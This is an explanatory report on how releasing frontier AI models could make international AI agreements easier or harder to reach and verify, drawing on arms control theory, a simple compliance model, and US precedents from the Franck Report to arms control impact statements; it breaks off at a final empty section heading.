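# How frontier AI releases affect the chances of future international agreements, and how to assess it

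## What would an international AI agreement need, and what can a release change?

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between states about how they, or the companies on their territory, may develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments have reached several since 2019. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews proposals for stricter agreements, notes that many of the existing ones rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Meanwhile, AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and a release can change both what governments want from an agreement and what they can enforce.

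Suppose a company plans to sell a model that finds security flaws in software better than any before it. The sale could make a treaty on such models easier or harder to reach in, say, five years. It might alarm ministers who had ignored the subject, but it might also persuade a rival government that the technology is too valuable to give up, or give that rival's engineers a product to copy. Anthropic, an American developer, has already faced a choice of this kind. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 opinion article in Persuasion, the company withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and later offered the public a scaled-back version named Fable 5.

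The official's question needs sharper terms before anyone can answer it, because "release" and "treaty" each cover very different things.

### Releases

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers often use training compute as a proxy for it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

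A release makes a model available outside its developer. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, access through an API (an interface by which other software calls the model), downloadable, and fully open. Fewer distinctions matter to a treaty negotiator. A model used only internally has not been released, and outsiders may not know what it can do. In a restricted release, only selected organisations may use the model. Paid access opens it to any customer but keeps it on computers that the developer controls. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers the developer keeps under it: enforcing rules of use, monitoring customers and revoking access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that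 the provider can also update or shut down every hosted copy if a problem appears.

An open-weight release gives up that control. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. After that, nobody can contain the model, and others can remove its safeguards, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. A treaty signed in 2031 could therefore require a company to change or withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already copied.

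### Agreements

The least demanding agreement is a hotline for AI incidents, like the one the United States and China have discussed. Each side agrees to answer the other's calls, which requires no inspections.

A political statement sets out shared aims without legal duties. In February 2026, 88 states endorsed the Delhi Declaration on AI, including the United States and China. The summit ran a day over because delegations could not agree on the wording. According to TechRider.ro's *A fost semnat cel mai amplu acord privind inteligența artificială* (2026), a clause describing the principles as voluntary and non-binding ended the deadlock by winning over twelve governments that had refused to sign. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reported that the United States was one of the twelve and had at first rejected any global governance of AI.

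A binding agreement creates duties under international law. It can start as a framework convention, which states general obligations and leaves specific limits for later. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did this, and the Montreal Protocol then set the limits. Most proposals for AI start with a limit, but their drafters disagree widely on where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues report suggested thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the lowest being about half the compute used to train GPT-2. Some drafts add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Scholefield and colleagues propose a compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could order a pause.

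The more demanding proposals are treaties with inspections. Belfield sketches an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Countries would get access to advanced chips for joining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a full treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

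The same release may help one of these and hurt another. If a model causes a frightening accident, both governments could set up a hotline within weeks and still be convinced that they must not fall behind.

### Three conditions of feasibility

Feasibility means the chance that states can conclude an agreement, check that the parties keep it, and hold it in force.

States have to want the agreement. Weisiger observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that discussion of arms control centres on the technical problem of proving compliance, although the first question is why adversaries negotiate at all. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John D. Maurer gives three motives (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds all of them in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government seeking advantage will ask for limits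 on whatever its rival does better, so a release that changes the ranking of the leading developers may also change which government wants to negotiate.

States must also be able to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Most of the theory concerns this condition, which the next two parts of this section cover.

Finally, the agreement has to survive cheating and outsiders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. Most of these terms cover how a single state may leave, and none specifies when the whole treaty lapses. Finke then considers a cap on training compute agreed between China and the NATO countries, where a non-signatory buys enough chips to train a model at the cap. He recommends that a departing member give four months' notice,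 because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. Roughly 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have longer notice periods. He also thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify withdrawal under the law of treaties. An open-weight release just below the cap would give such an outsider a head start.

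### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Arming is expensive, and two rivals that disarmed to the same degree could save money while keeping their relative strength. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do this because inspectors checking for secret cheating would also see other things. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

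Coe and Vaynman's formal model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. In each period the first state can invest secretly in weapons. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Cheating is therefore discovered with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), either because the finished weapon becomes known or because the monitors catch the attempt. The state complies if the rewards of the deal, weighted by that probability, are at least equal to its expected gain from arming minus the cost. This sets a minimum for τ, which they call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because greater openness also reveals bases, stocks and weak points, and past a certain level the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this information than by honouring the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the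 minimum is no higher than the maximum.

It follows that if inspections revealed only whether the parties were complying, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could increase monitoring until it was strong enough.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no limits on aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections such limits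 would have required, partly because they would have revealed how small its own stocks were. In the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count the missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspectors. American negotiators dropped their demand to go anywhere at any time and settled for a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The cases were chosen for their variety, and officials' motives are inferred from archives, so other causes are possible, but the pattern holds across very different weapons.

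An inspector who visits a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model might also obtain customers' data or the methods that make a permitted model good. Coe and Vaynman list three things that ease this problem: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state complies, better sensors for watching from outside, and open societies, which are easier to observe. A release makes outside observation somewhat easier, because a foreign government can buy access to a model on sale and test what it can do, which it can't do with a model used only internally.

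### Technology with civilian and military uses

Coe and Vaynman note that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because only warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian objects. In 2023, two political scientists developed this intuition into a broader theory and tested it on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with. They describe dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian applications, along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much sensitive information that monitoring would reveal.

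| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections would reveal too much, but intelligence often suffices: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate: nuclear fuel production | A "dead zone" for agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

The only agreement on any of the five technologies in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

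The two researchers expect AI to land in the dead zone too. A military AI system will probably look like its civilian relatives, with any sign of its purpose deep in the code, and AI will be built into so many other systems that states will refuse to open it to foreign inspectors. They call these obstacles insurmountable and suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although governments could then react only after the damage was done. This is a forecast, since AI was not one of their twenty-four cases. Their history also shows that a technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles, and missile talks stalled over inspections. Once the missiles went into silos, the difference was visible from orbit. Satellites became harder to tell apart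 as their uses multiplied, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one.

Researchers disagree about what inspectors would need to observe to verify an AI treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds that AI compares unfavourably with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on all eight dimensions it considers, partly because inspectors cannot see software. But Mauricio Baker, whose work appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argues that verification might become as manageable as in the nuclear case if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Belfield adds that each item under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can constrain frontier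 development in ways that independent auditors can check.

Both camps can be right about different treaties. A ban on military AI belongs in the dead zone because inspectors would have to tell military programs from civilian ones. A cap on the largest training runs is closer to the nuclear case because inspectors would be looking for big buildings full of chips. The match is imperfect, since, as Gan notes, serving customers, training new models and safety research all use the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could also make checking much harder. A wide release pushes AI towards heavier integration. Once hospitals, banks and defence ministries run on the same model, an inspector at its data centre can learn something about all of them.

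### A simple model of compliance

A small calculation with invented numbers helps distinguish these effects. No one has measured these values for a real government.

Suppose that complying with an agreement is worth V to a state. Cheating without detection is worth B, and cheating with detection costs it L. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. The state complies when V is at least that large, which rearranges to

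p ≥ (B − V) / (B + L).

With V = 4, B = 10 and L = 5, the other parties must have at least a 6/15, or 0.40, chance of catching a cheat.

| Case | V | B | L | Detection required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 |
| The release makes the prize look bigger | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.64 |
| The release makes mutual restraint look more valuable | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| It does both | 7 | 20 | 5 | 0.52 |
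| No release, and a detected cheat gains and loses nothing | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

A model that breaks into computer networks could raise B, the gain from cheating, because a government sees what it would gain by building a better one in secret. It could also raise V, the value of restraint, if the same government concludes that it would be safer if nobody had such a model. If existing monitoring catches half of all cheating, the agreement holds before the release. After the release, it still holds if only V rises, fails if only B rises, and narrowly fails if both rise. V would have to rise from 4 to 10 to offset a doubling of B from 10 to 20. Someone assessing the release therefore has to estimate the size of both changes, and evidence that ministers are alarmed helps with only one of them.

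L matters as much as detection, although it gets less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify limits on AI chips, covers detection but not what response would deter a violator. If the other side detects the cheating and does nothing, the violator keeps the full prize of 10, and no amount of monitoring makes compliance worthwhile.

The designers of an agreement can also try to reduce B. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out one approach, which is to compare agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race, and to prefer the one where the gain is smallest. More hopefully, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather see everyone hold back than get ahead alone, and races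 only because it doubts the other. In that case V is larger than B, the required probability drops below zero, and a treaty would probably need little enforcement. Much of the disagreement about how strict an AI treaty must be is about whether governments have these preferences.

Gan's more elaborate model contains the same inequality. In the worked example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and discovery followed by an open race 1.0. To make cheating unattractive, the probability of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. At that probability, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

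Gan adds timing to the analysis. Detection is useful only if it comes before a cheating country has caught up with the leader. Because computing power keeps growing during a pause, catching up takes less time the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example it takes 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, and each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from cooperating. In the example that limit arrives after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to national survival and control, so these durations are not predictions, but the mechanism is useful. The lagging country in the example owes 81 per cent of its early progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader.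 Gan does not model releases, but a release is one way for knowledge to spread, especially when a rival can download the weights or train its own model on the released model's outputs (distillation). A release that helps the lagging country catch up would therefore leave less time to respond to cheating.

### Whether a binding agreement is desirable

All of this concerns whether states could reach and keep an agreement. Whether they should is a separate dispute.

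The strongest case for an international agreement comes from people who think the present course may end in human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher of MIRI, 2025) compares four futures and rates an internationally coordinated halt as the least likely to end in loss of control, misuse or war. Others want international rules but not necessarily a halt. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal work to regulate AI internationally. After leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions.

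Opponents raise several objections. One is that limits weaken whoever observes them. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi, argued that strategic autonomy comes from possessing the technology, not from limiting it. Another is that violations go unpunished. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on its opponents' violations and keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped (NIPP 2026). In the terms of the calculation above, this is a claim that L is close to zero, or worse. The strength of this objection depends on whether a particular treaty fixes the response to violations in advance. Some critics think arms control is futile whatever its terms, because states' interests conflict and keep changing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)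 describes this position before arguing the opposite.

An agreement could also concentrate power. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued in Delhi for decentralised development as a protection against totalitarian regimes, and a treaty that reserved the strongest models for one international laboratory would centralise it. Barnett and Scher themselves give their proposed halt a middling score on the risk of locking in a bad political order, and they concede that it would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. Finke assumes that governments entering an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth, which they would give up for as long as the limits lasted.

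Some people accept the aim but think it is too early for an agreement. The state of testing gives them a good argument. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a treaty that made permission depend on such tests would need more than they can deliver. Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, which also suggests that it is too early. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and recommends an international standards body as the realistic step for now. The usual reply is that waiting is also risky. If Gan's mechanism is right, an agreement that is possible while one country leads by several months may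 no longer be possible once the two are level.

An assessment of feasibility doesn't have to settle this dispute. The estimate is as useful to a ministry that thinks a compute treaty would only constrain its own government as it is to one trying to negotiate the treaty, although the first would welcome a release that made the treaty less likely and the second would regret it.

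## Have governments assessed such effects before?

No government seems to have assessed how releasing a commercial AI model would affect a future treaty. Governments have faced the same question about weapons, and enough American records are public to show who predicted what. In 1945, in 1952 and again around 1969, advisers or legislators warned that using or testing a new weapon would damage the chance of an agreement to limit it, but the US government went ahead each time. Congress required assessments of this kind by law from 1975 to 1994.

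### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret paper on the politics of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that every great power would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of mutual trust could prevent a treaty against it. If America dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and suddenly used. The group proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and offering to renounce it under international supervision.

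They also considered what to do if a treaty was unlikely. Any revelation would then start an arms race, and the United States would do better to postpone even a demonstration while it built up a stockpile, which they expected to take five or six years. Delay was also risky, because leaks could start the race anyway and a secret programme would feed distrust. Whether to hold a demonstration therefore depended on how feasible a treaty was, but using the bomb by surprise looked like a mistake in both cases.

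Some of the Franck Report's forecasts can be checked. The report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

Franck took the paper to Washington on 12 June, but an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had a scientific panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. Contrary to the paper, it also predicted that military use might serve the peace best, provided Washington told its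 allies first. On 21 June the committee agreed with the panel and recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning.

Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that the Soviet project became a crash programme after Hiroshima and that the 1946 United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but took much longer than ten years to catch up with the United States.

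The forecast of the first Soviet bomb was good, but it is little evidence on whether surprise use spoiled the talks. The Chicago group knew that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940, but not that the spy Klaus Fuchs was passing on the rest. By the group's own reasoning, a demonstration would also have started a race if no treaty followed at once. The Soviet crash programme fits the group's warning, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Stalin had learned the bomb worked. Telling the two apart would require knowing how Moscow would have responded to a demonstration and an offer, and nobody made the offer.

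### The first hydrogen bomb test

In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission unanimously hoped that the country could avoid developing a hydrogen bomb, which can release hundreds of times the energy of the Hiroshima weapon. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, also proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to build one. The pledge would need no inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect any test, as they had just detected the first Soviet fission bomb.

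President Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote three decades afterwards in The New York Review of Books that Truman chose correctly between the two options before him, a crash programme and unilateral restraint. Nobody had offered him a third option, a mutual ban on tests. The staff of the three-man committee advising him never studied it, and there is no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. Bundy blames secrecy, as well as divisions between agencies, because the idea combined a technical fact about detection with a political judgement about what Moscow would accept.

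The idea came back in 1952, when the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested in May, as an illustration and not a firm proposal, that Washington offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if Moscow gave the same assurance. The United States would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that a deal without inspection would undercut the official American position, which put disclosure and verification first. Those present agreed that the idea deserved careful study.

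By September the panel had gone further and advised against holding the first test that autumn. It argued that the test would end the best remaining chance of a ban, since a ban would be simplest while neither side had shown that the weapon worked. It also thought that a new president should make the decision, because the test was planned for within days of an election. In October senior officials rejected a postponement. The United States exploded the device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union first tested a weapon with thermonuclear reactions in August 1953.

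The American and Soviet tests were less than ten months apart, too close for the first to have caused the second. Both governments had decided to develop the weapon by about 1950, and Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation. The American test therefore did not start the race, though it may have removed an opportunity to stop it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. Support for a test ban grew from the mid-1950s, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Like Bush's suggestion, it relied on each side's own instruments to detect tests, but by then both sides had hydrogen bombs.

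The treaty is good evidence that the two governments could accept such an agreement, but it does not show that Stalin would have signed one in 1952, during the Korean War. At the May meeting Paul Nitze, who headed the department's policy planning, said that the Russians probably did not want progress on disarmament, and that no limitation scheme could take effect without an armistice in Korea. Bundy became the panel's secretary, so he has a personal stake in his judgement that a great opportunity "may have been missed". But he concedes that Oppenheimer never gave solid reasons for hoping that unilateral American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint.

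One part of his case doesn't depend on Soviet intentions. The physicist Herbert York later compared both sides' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up in time. If so, proposing a ban would have carried little military risk, even if Moscow had refused or cheated. Bundy adds that no president could have withstood the political damage of appearing to fall behind.

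### Missiles with several warheads

By the late 1960s American engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). As with the hydrogen bomb, a ban would have been easy to check at first, because neither side could rely on the system without flight tests, which the other side could watch by radar. Once one side had finished its tests, satellites could still count its missiles but not the warheads on each.

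In August 1968, President Johnson allowed the first flight tests of missiles with multiple warheads, days before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the planned arms talks. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation to the talks, pressed for a joint halt to testing. Senator Edward Brooke gathered some forty co-sponsors for a resolution calling for the same. Critics of the tests predicted that continuing them would put a ban out of reach. They also predicted that the Soviet Union would follow, leaving both countries less secure because a few missiles could then destroy many silos. President Nixon did not suspend the tests, and the first of these missiles entered service in June 1970, during the talks.

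Both predictions came true. SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but left warheads unlimited. The Soviet Union began testing missiles with several warheads in 1973 and deployed them in the middle of the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world of such missiles. SALT II capped them in 1979. Under its counting rule, any missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads counted as carrying them.

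In the negotiations over multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), each side made an offer it had reason to expect the other would refuse. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet delegation proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. Washington refused because it could not check production and because the Soviets could use the tests to catch up. The Pentagon also wanted the missiles to counter Soviet missile defences, and might have blocked any ban.

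The critics nonetheless have the stronger argument. A test ban in 1970 would have frozen a lead that the Americans already had, so Moscow had a strong reason to reject it. In the summer of 1968, neither side had flown the system, so Moscow did not yet have that reason. History supports this prediction better than the other two.

### A legal duty to assess

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), founded in 1961, was the one American agency whose job was to advocate arms control. By 1974 some members of Congress thought it had become too timid to do so. In January 1975 Representative Clement Zablocki introduced a bill that borrowed from environmental law. Before a department asked Congress to fund a large weapons programme, it would have to send ACDA a detailed statement of the programme's effect on arms control and of alternatives to the programme. ACDA would write its own appraisal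 within thirty days, and Congress would receive both documents.

The executive branch disliked the requirement. Hoffmann (1975), the Defense Department's general counsel, told the House Armed Services Committee that private persons could use such statements to challenge sensitive defence policies in court, as they were already doing under environmental law. A National Security Council memorandum in the same file as Hoffmann's letter lists further objections, including that the requirement would make ACDA the adversary of the departments it depended on, limit it to whatever information the law specified, and lead Congress to argue about the adequacy of the paperwork instead of the weapons. State and ACDA wanted a compromise because they expected Congress to pass something harsher otherwise. Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, sided with the Pentagon.

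Congress passed a compromise in November 1975 as section 36 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. It covered three kinds of programme:

- any programme for nuclear weapons, or for facilities or vehicles intended mainly to deliver them, whatever its cost;
- any programme for other armaments or military facilities with an estimated cost above $250 million in total or $50 million a year;
- any other programme "involving weapons systems or technology" that the sponsoring agency or ACDA's director believed might significantly affect arms control policy or negotiations.

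The sponsoring agency had to give ACDA's director full and timely information about every such programme. The director was to analyse the programme's impact and advise the National Security Council, the budget office and the agency. Any request to Congress for funding had to include "a complete statement" analysing the impact, though for the third category only if the National Security Council agreed that the impact was significant. Committees of Congress could also ask the director for advice.

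Unlike Zablocki's bill, this version did not automatically give Congress a separate ACDA appraisal or require the statement to discuss alternatives. A new clause also barred courts from enforcing the section or reviewing how well an agency had carried it out, which resolved Hoffmann's main objection.

### How the statements worked in practice

The best evidence on the early years comes from *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO staff studied the law and its history, interviewed officials at the five bodies involved, and compared how the government had prepared its first two sets of statements. They also compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the statements that resulted. They did not evaluate the statements themselves,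 because the Congressional Research Service was doing that.

Staats judged both sets unsatisfactory. The first reached Congress in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the defence budget the statements were meant to inform. Most of the statements were one paragraph long and dwelt on the programme's advantages. The second set, in January 1977, came with a useful overview by the State Department, but the individual statements were still only a few paragraphs long. The government also listed 76 programmes that it described as having no impact on the face of it. These included a fleet tug and ammunition stocks, but also howitzers able to fire nuclear shells and a nuclear missile carried by bombers. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of the 76 needed statements.

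| Budget year | What met the legal test | What Congress received |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | About 70 programmes, by ACDA's estimate | 16 statements |
| 1978 | 102 programmes, by the government's own count | 26 statements and a list of 76 programmes |
| 1979 | 300 budget items, by the GAO's count | Statements covering about half of the items |

The statement on the air-launched cruise missile illustrates the quality of the second set. It declared the missile consistent with every American obligation, policy and negotiation, and explained that the missile would keep old bombers useful and was too slow for a surprise attack. It admitted that limits on the missile would be hard to verify, since the range depends on the flight path and the balance of fuel and payload, which outsiders can't observe. This was the feature most likely to trouble a treaty, but the statement then turned to the advantage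 that American technology gave over Soviet numbers. It did not estimate whether deployment would make the agreement then under negotiation easier or harder to reach.

Much of the trouble came from disputes over what words meant. Defense argued that "negotiations" meant formal talks already in progress. ACDA and the National Security Council staff wanted to consider which future options a programme might open or close. Defense prevailed, so the statements covered current agreements and negotiating positions. Staats thought this too narrow, though he did not want heavy speculation about talks that might never happen. The agencies shared only three broad criteria: the programme's effect on negotiations, its consistency with government policy, and its compliance with existing agreements. ACDA had drafted more specific questions, such as whether a programme would make deployments harder to count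 or a crisis more dangerous, but never formally adopted them.

A programme's cost was a poor guide to its effect on arms control. An ACDA official told the auditors that cheap chemical or biological weapons could do more damage to arms control than some systems costing many millions. The financial test also gave departments a reason to split programmes into smaller pieces, although the auditors found no department doing so deliberately. AI laws that apply above a training compute threshold run the same two risks, because they can miss important models trained with less compute and give developers a reason to split up training runs.

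The officials who knew most about a weapon also had the most to lose from an honest statement about it. "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot," a Defense official complained. Defense staff who had once answered ACDA's questions by telephone began to demand meetings, and sometimes let ACDA's analysts read documents but not take notes. The 1975 National Security Council memorandum had predicted something like this, although the prediction came from the side that could make it come true. ACDA could have appealed, but chose not to because it might have lost access to information for current negotiations. Its staff spent 6,400 hours on the second set of statements, much of that time defending the agency's reading of the law.

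ACDA's ten internal analyses suggest that having the agency draft the statements would not have improved them much. The analyses were longer than the published statements and contained more information, but not much more analysis, and only a few named drawbacks that the final versions had left out. Staats notes that ACDA might have written differently for Congress than for its own director. He still recommended a larger role for the agency, because it had the expertise and less of a stake in the programmes, and because a single responsible body would be easier to hold to account.

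The National Security Council largely accepted his criticisms and promised that ACDA would prepare most of the next set of statements, using proper criteria. *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements*, a memorandum on the new procedure, called for ACDA's staff to circulate draft analyses for comment and for the sponsors to supply the descriptions and funding figures. The statements arrived in March 1978, and GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found that they covered only about half of the 300 budget items that met the legal test. ACDA had judged some items insignificant and overlooked others. The Department of Energy had not given ACDA a complete budget, and ACDA had worked from the previous year's papers.

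### Whether the duty covered civilian technology

ACDA also wanted statements on civilian technology that could help other countries build weapons. Its main example was the breeder reactor, which produces plutonium while generating electricity. ACDA read "technology" in the phrase "weapons systems or technology" to mean technology of any kind. The Department of Energy read it to mean only weapons technology, and asked the Justice Department to decide.

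In February 1978, the Justice Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (1978) sided with Energy. Larry Hammond, the official who signed the opinion, reasoned that the other two categories concerned weapons and that the third was meant to cover smaller programmes of the same type. He also cited a 1975 amendment by Representative Simon, which would have required ACDA to report on the arms control impact of every commercial sale of nuclear material to a foreign country before the government allowed it. The chair of the House had ruled the amendment out of order because the section dealt only with information about defence systems.

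Within six months, Congress replaced the disputed phrase with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems" in *Public Law 95-338* (1978). That overturned the opinion's result, at least for civilian technology with a possible military use. The law also let one statement cover a group of related programmes, which addressed a complaint that judging each weapon alone made little sense. It also required an unclassified version of every secret statement.

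### Why environmental statements lasted

The arms control statements continued until the early 1990s. Koplow's law article *Un-Repeal*, which compares them with environmental impact statements, calls the arms control statements a conspicuous failure that consumed immense bureaucratic effort and hardly ever changed an outcome. Environmental impact statements, which the United States had introduced a few years before the arms control ones, quickly became routine and spread to other levels of government and other countries.

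Environmental impact statements had not begun well either. After the National Environmental Policy Act became law in January 1970, most federal agencies held that it did not apply to their programmes, or that administrative staff could write the statement once the project was ready for approval. Lawsuits changed this. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to comply with the act when licensing a nuclear power station, and agencies learned that an inadequate statement could hold up a project. Nobody could use the courts to hold up a project over an inadequate arms control statement, because Congress had barred judicial review of those statements.

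Access to the courts is probably the largest difference, but the arms control statements had other disadvantages. An environmental statement has readers with a direct interest, such as people who live beside a planned road, and its drafters must compare alternatives and answer public comments. Arms control statements had a much smaller audience, and part of their content was secret. Court review might not have helped much. In 1981 the Supreme Court declined to make the Navy publish an environmental statement on a site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, because a trial would have exposed military secrets.

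Koplow wants to bring the statements back in a modified form, using what has worked elsewhere. He argues that they would support wider and more systematic analysis before important decisions, treat arms control as part of security policy, and give Congress and the public timely information for debate. The GAO's findings support his account of what went wrong more clearly than his proposal. Some faults, such as late delivery and vague criteria, are easy to correct, but the sponsor's interest in a favourable statement is not. ACDA's analysts did not share that interest, yet their analyses were only modestly better.

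### What is left of the law

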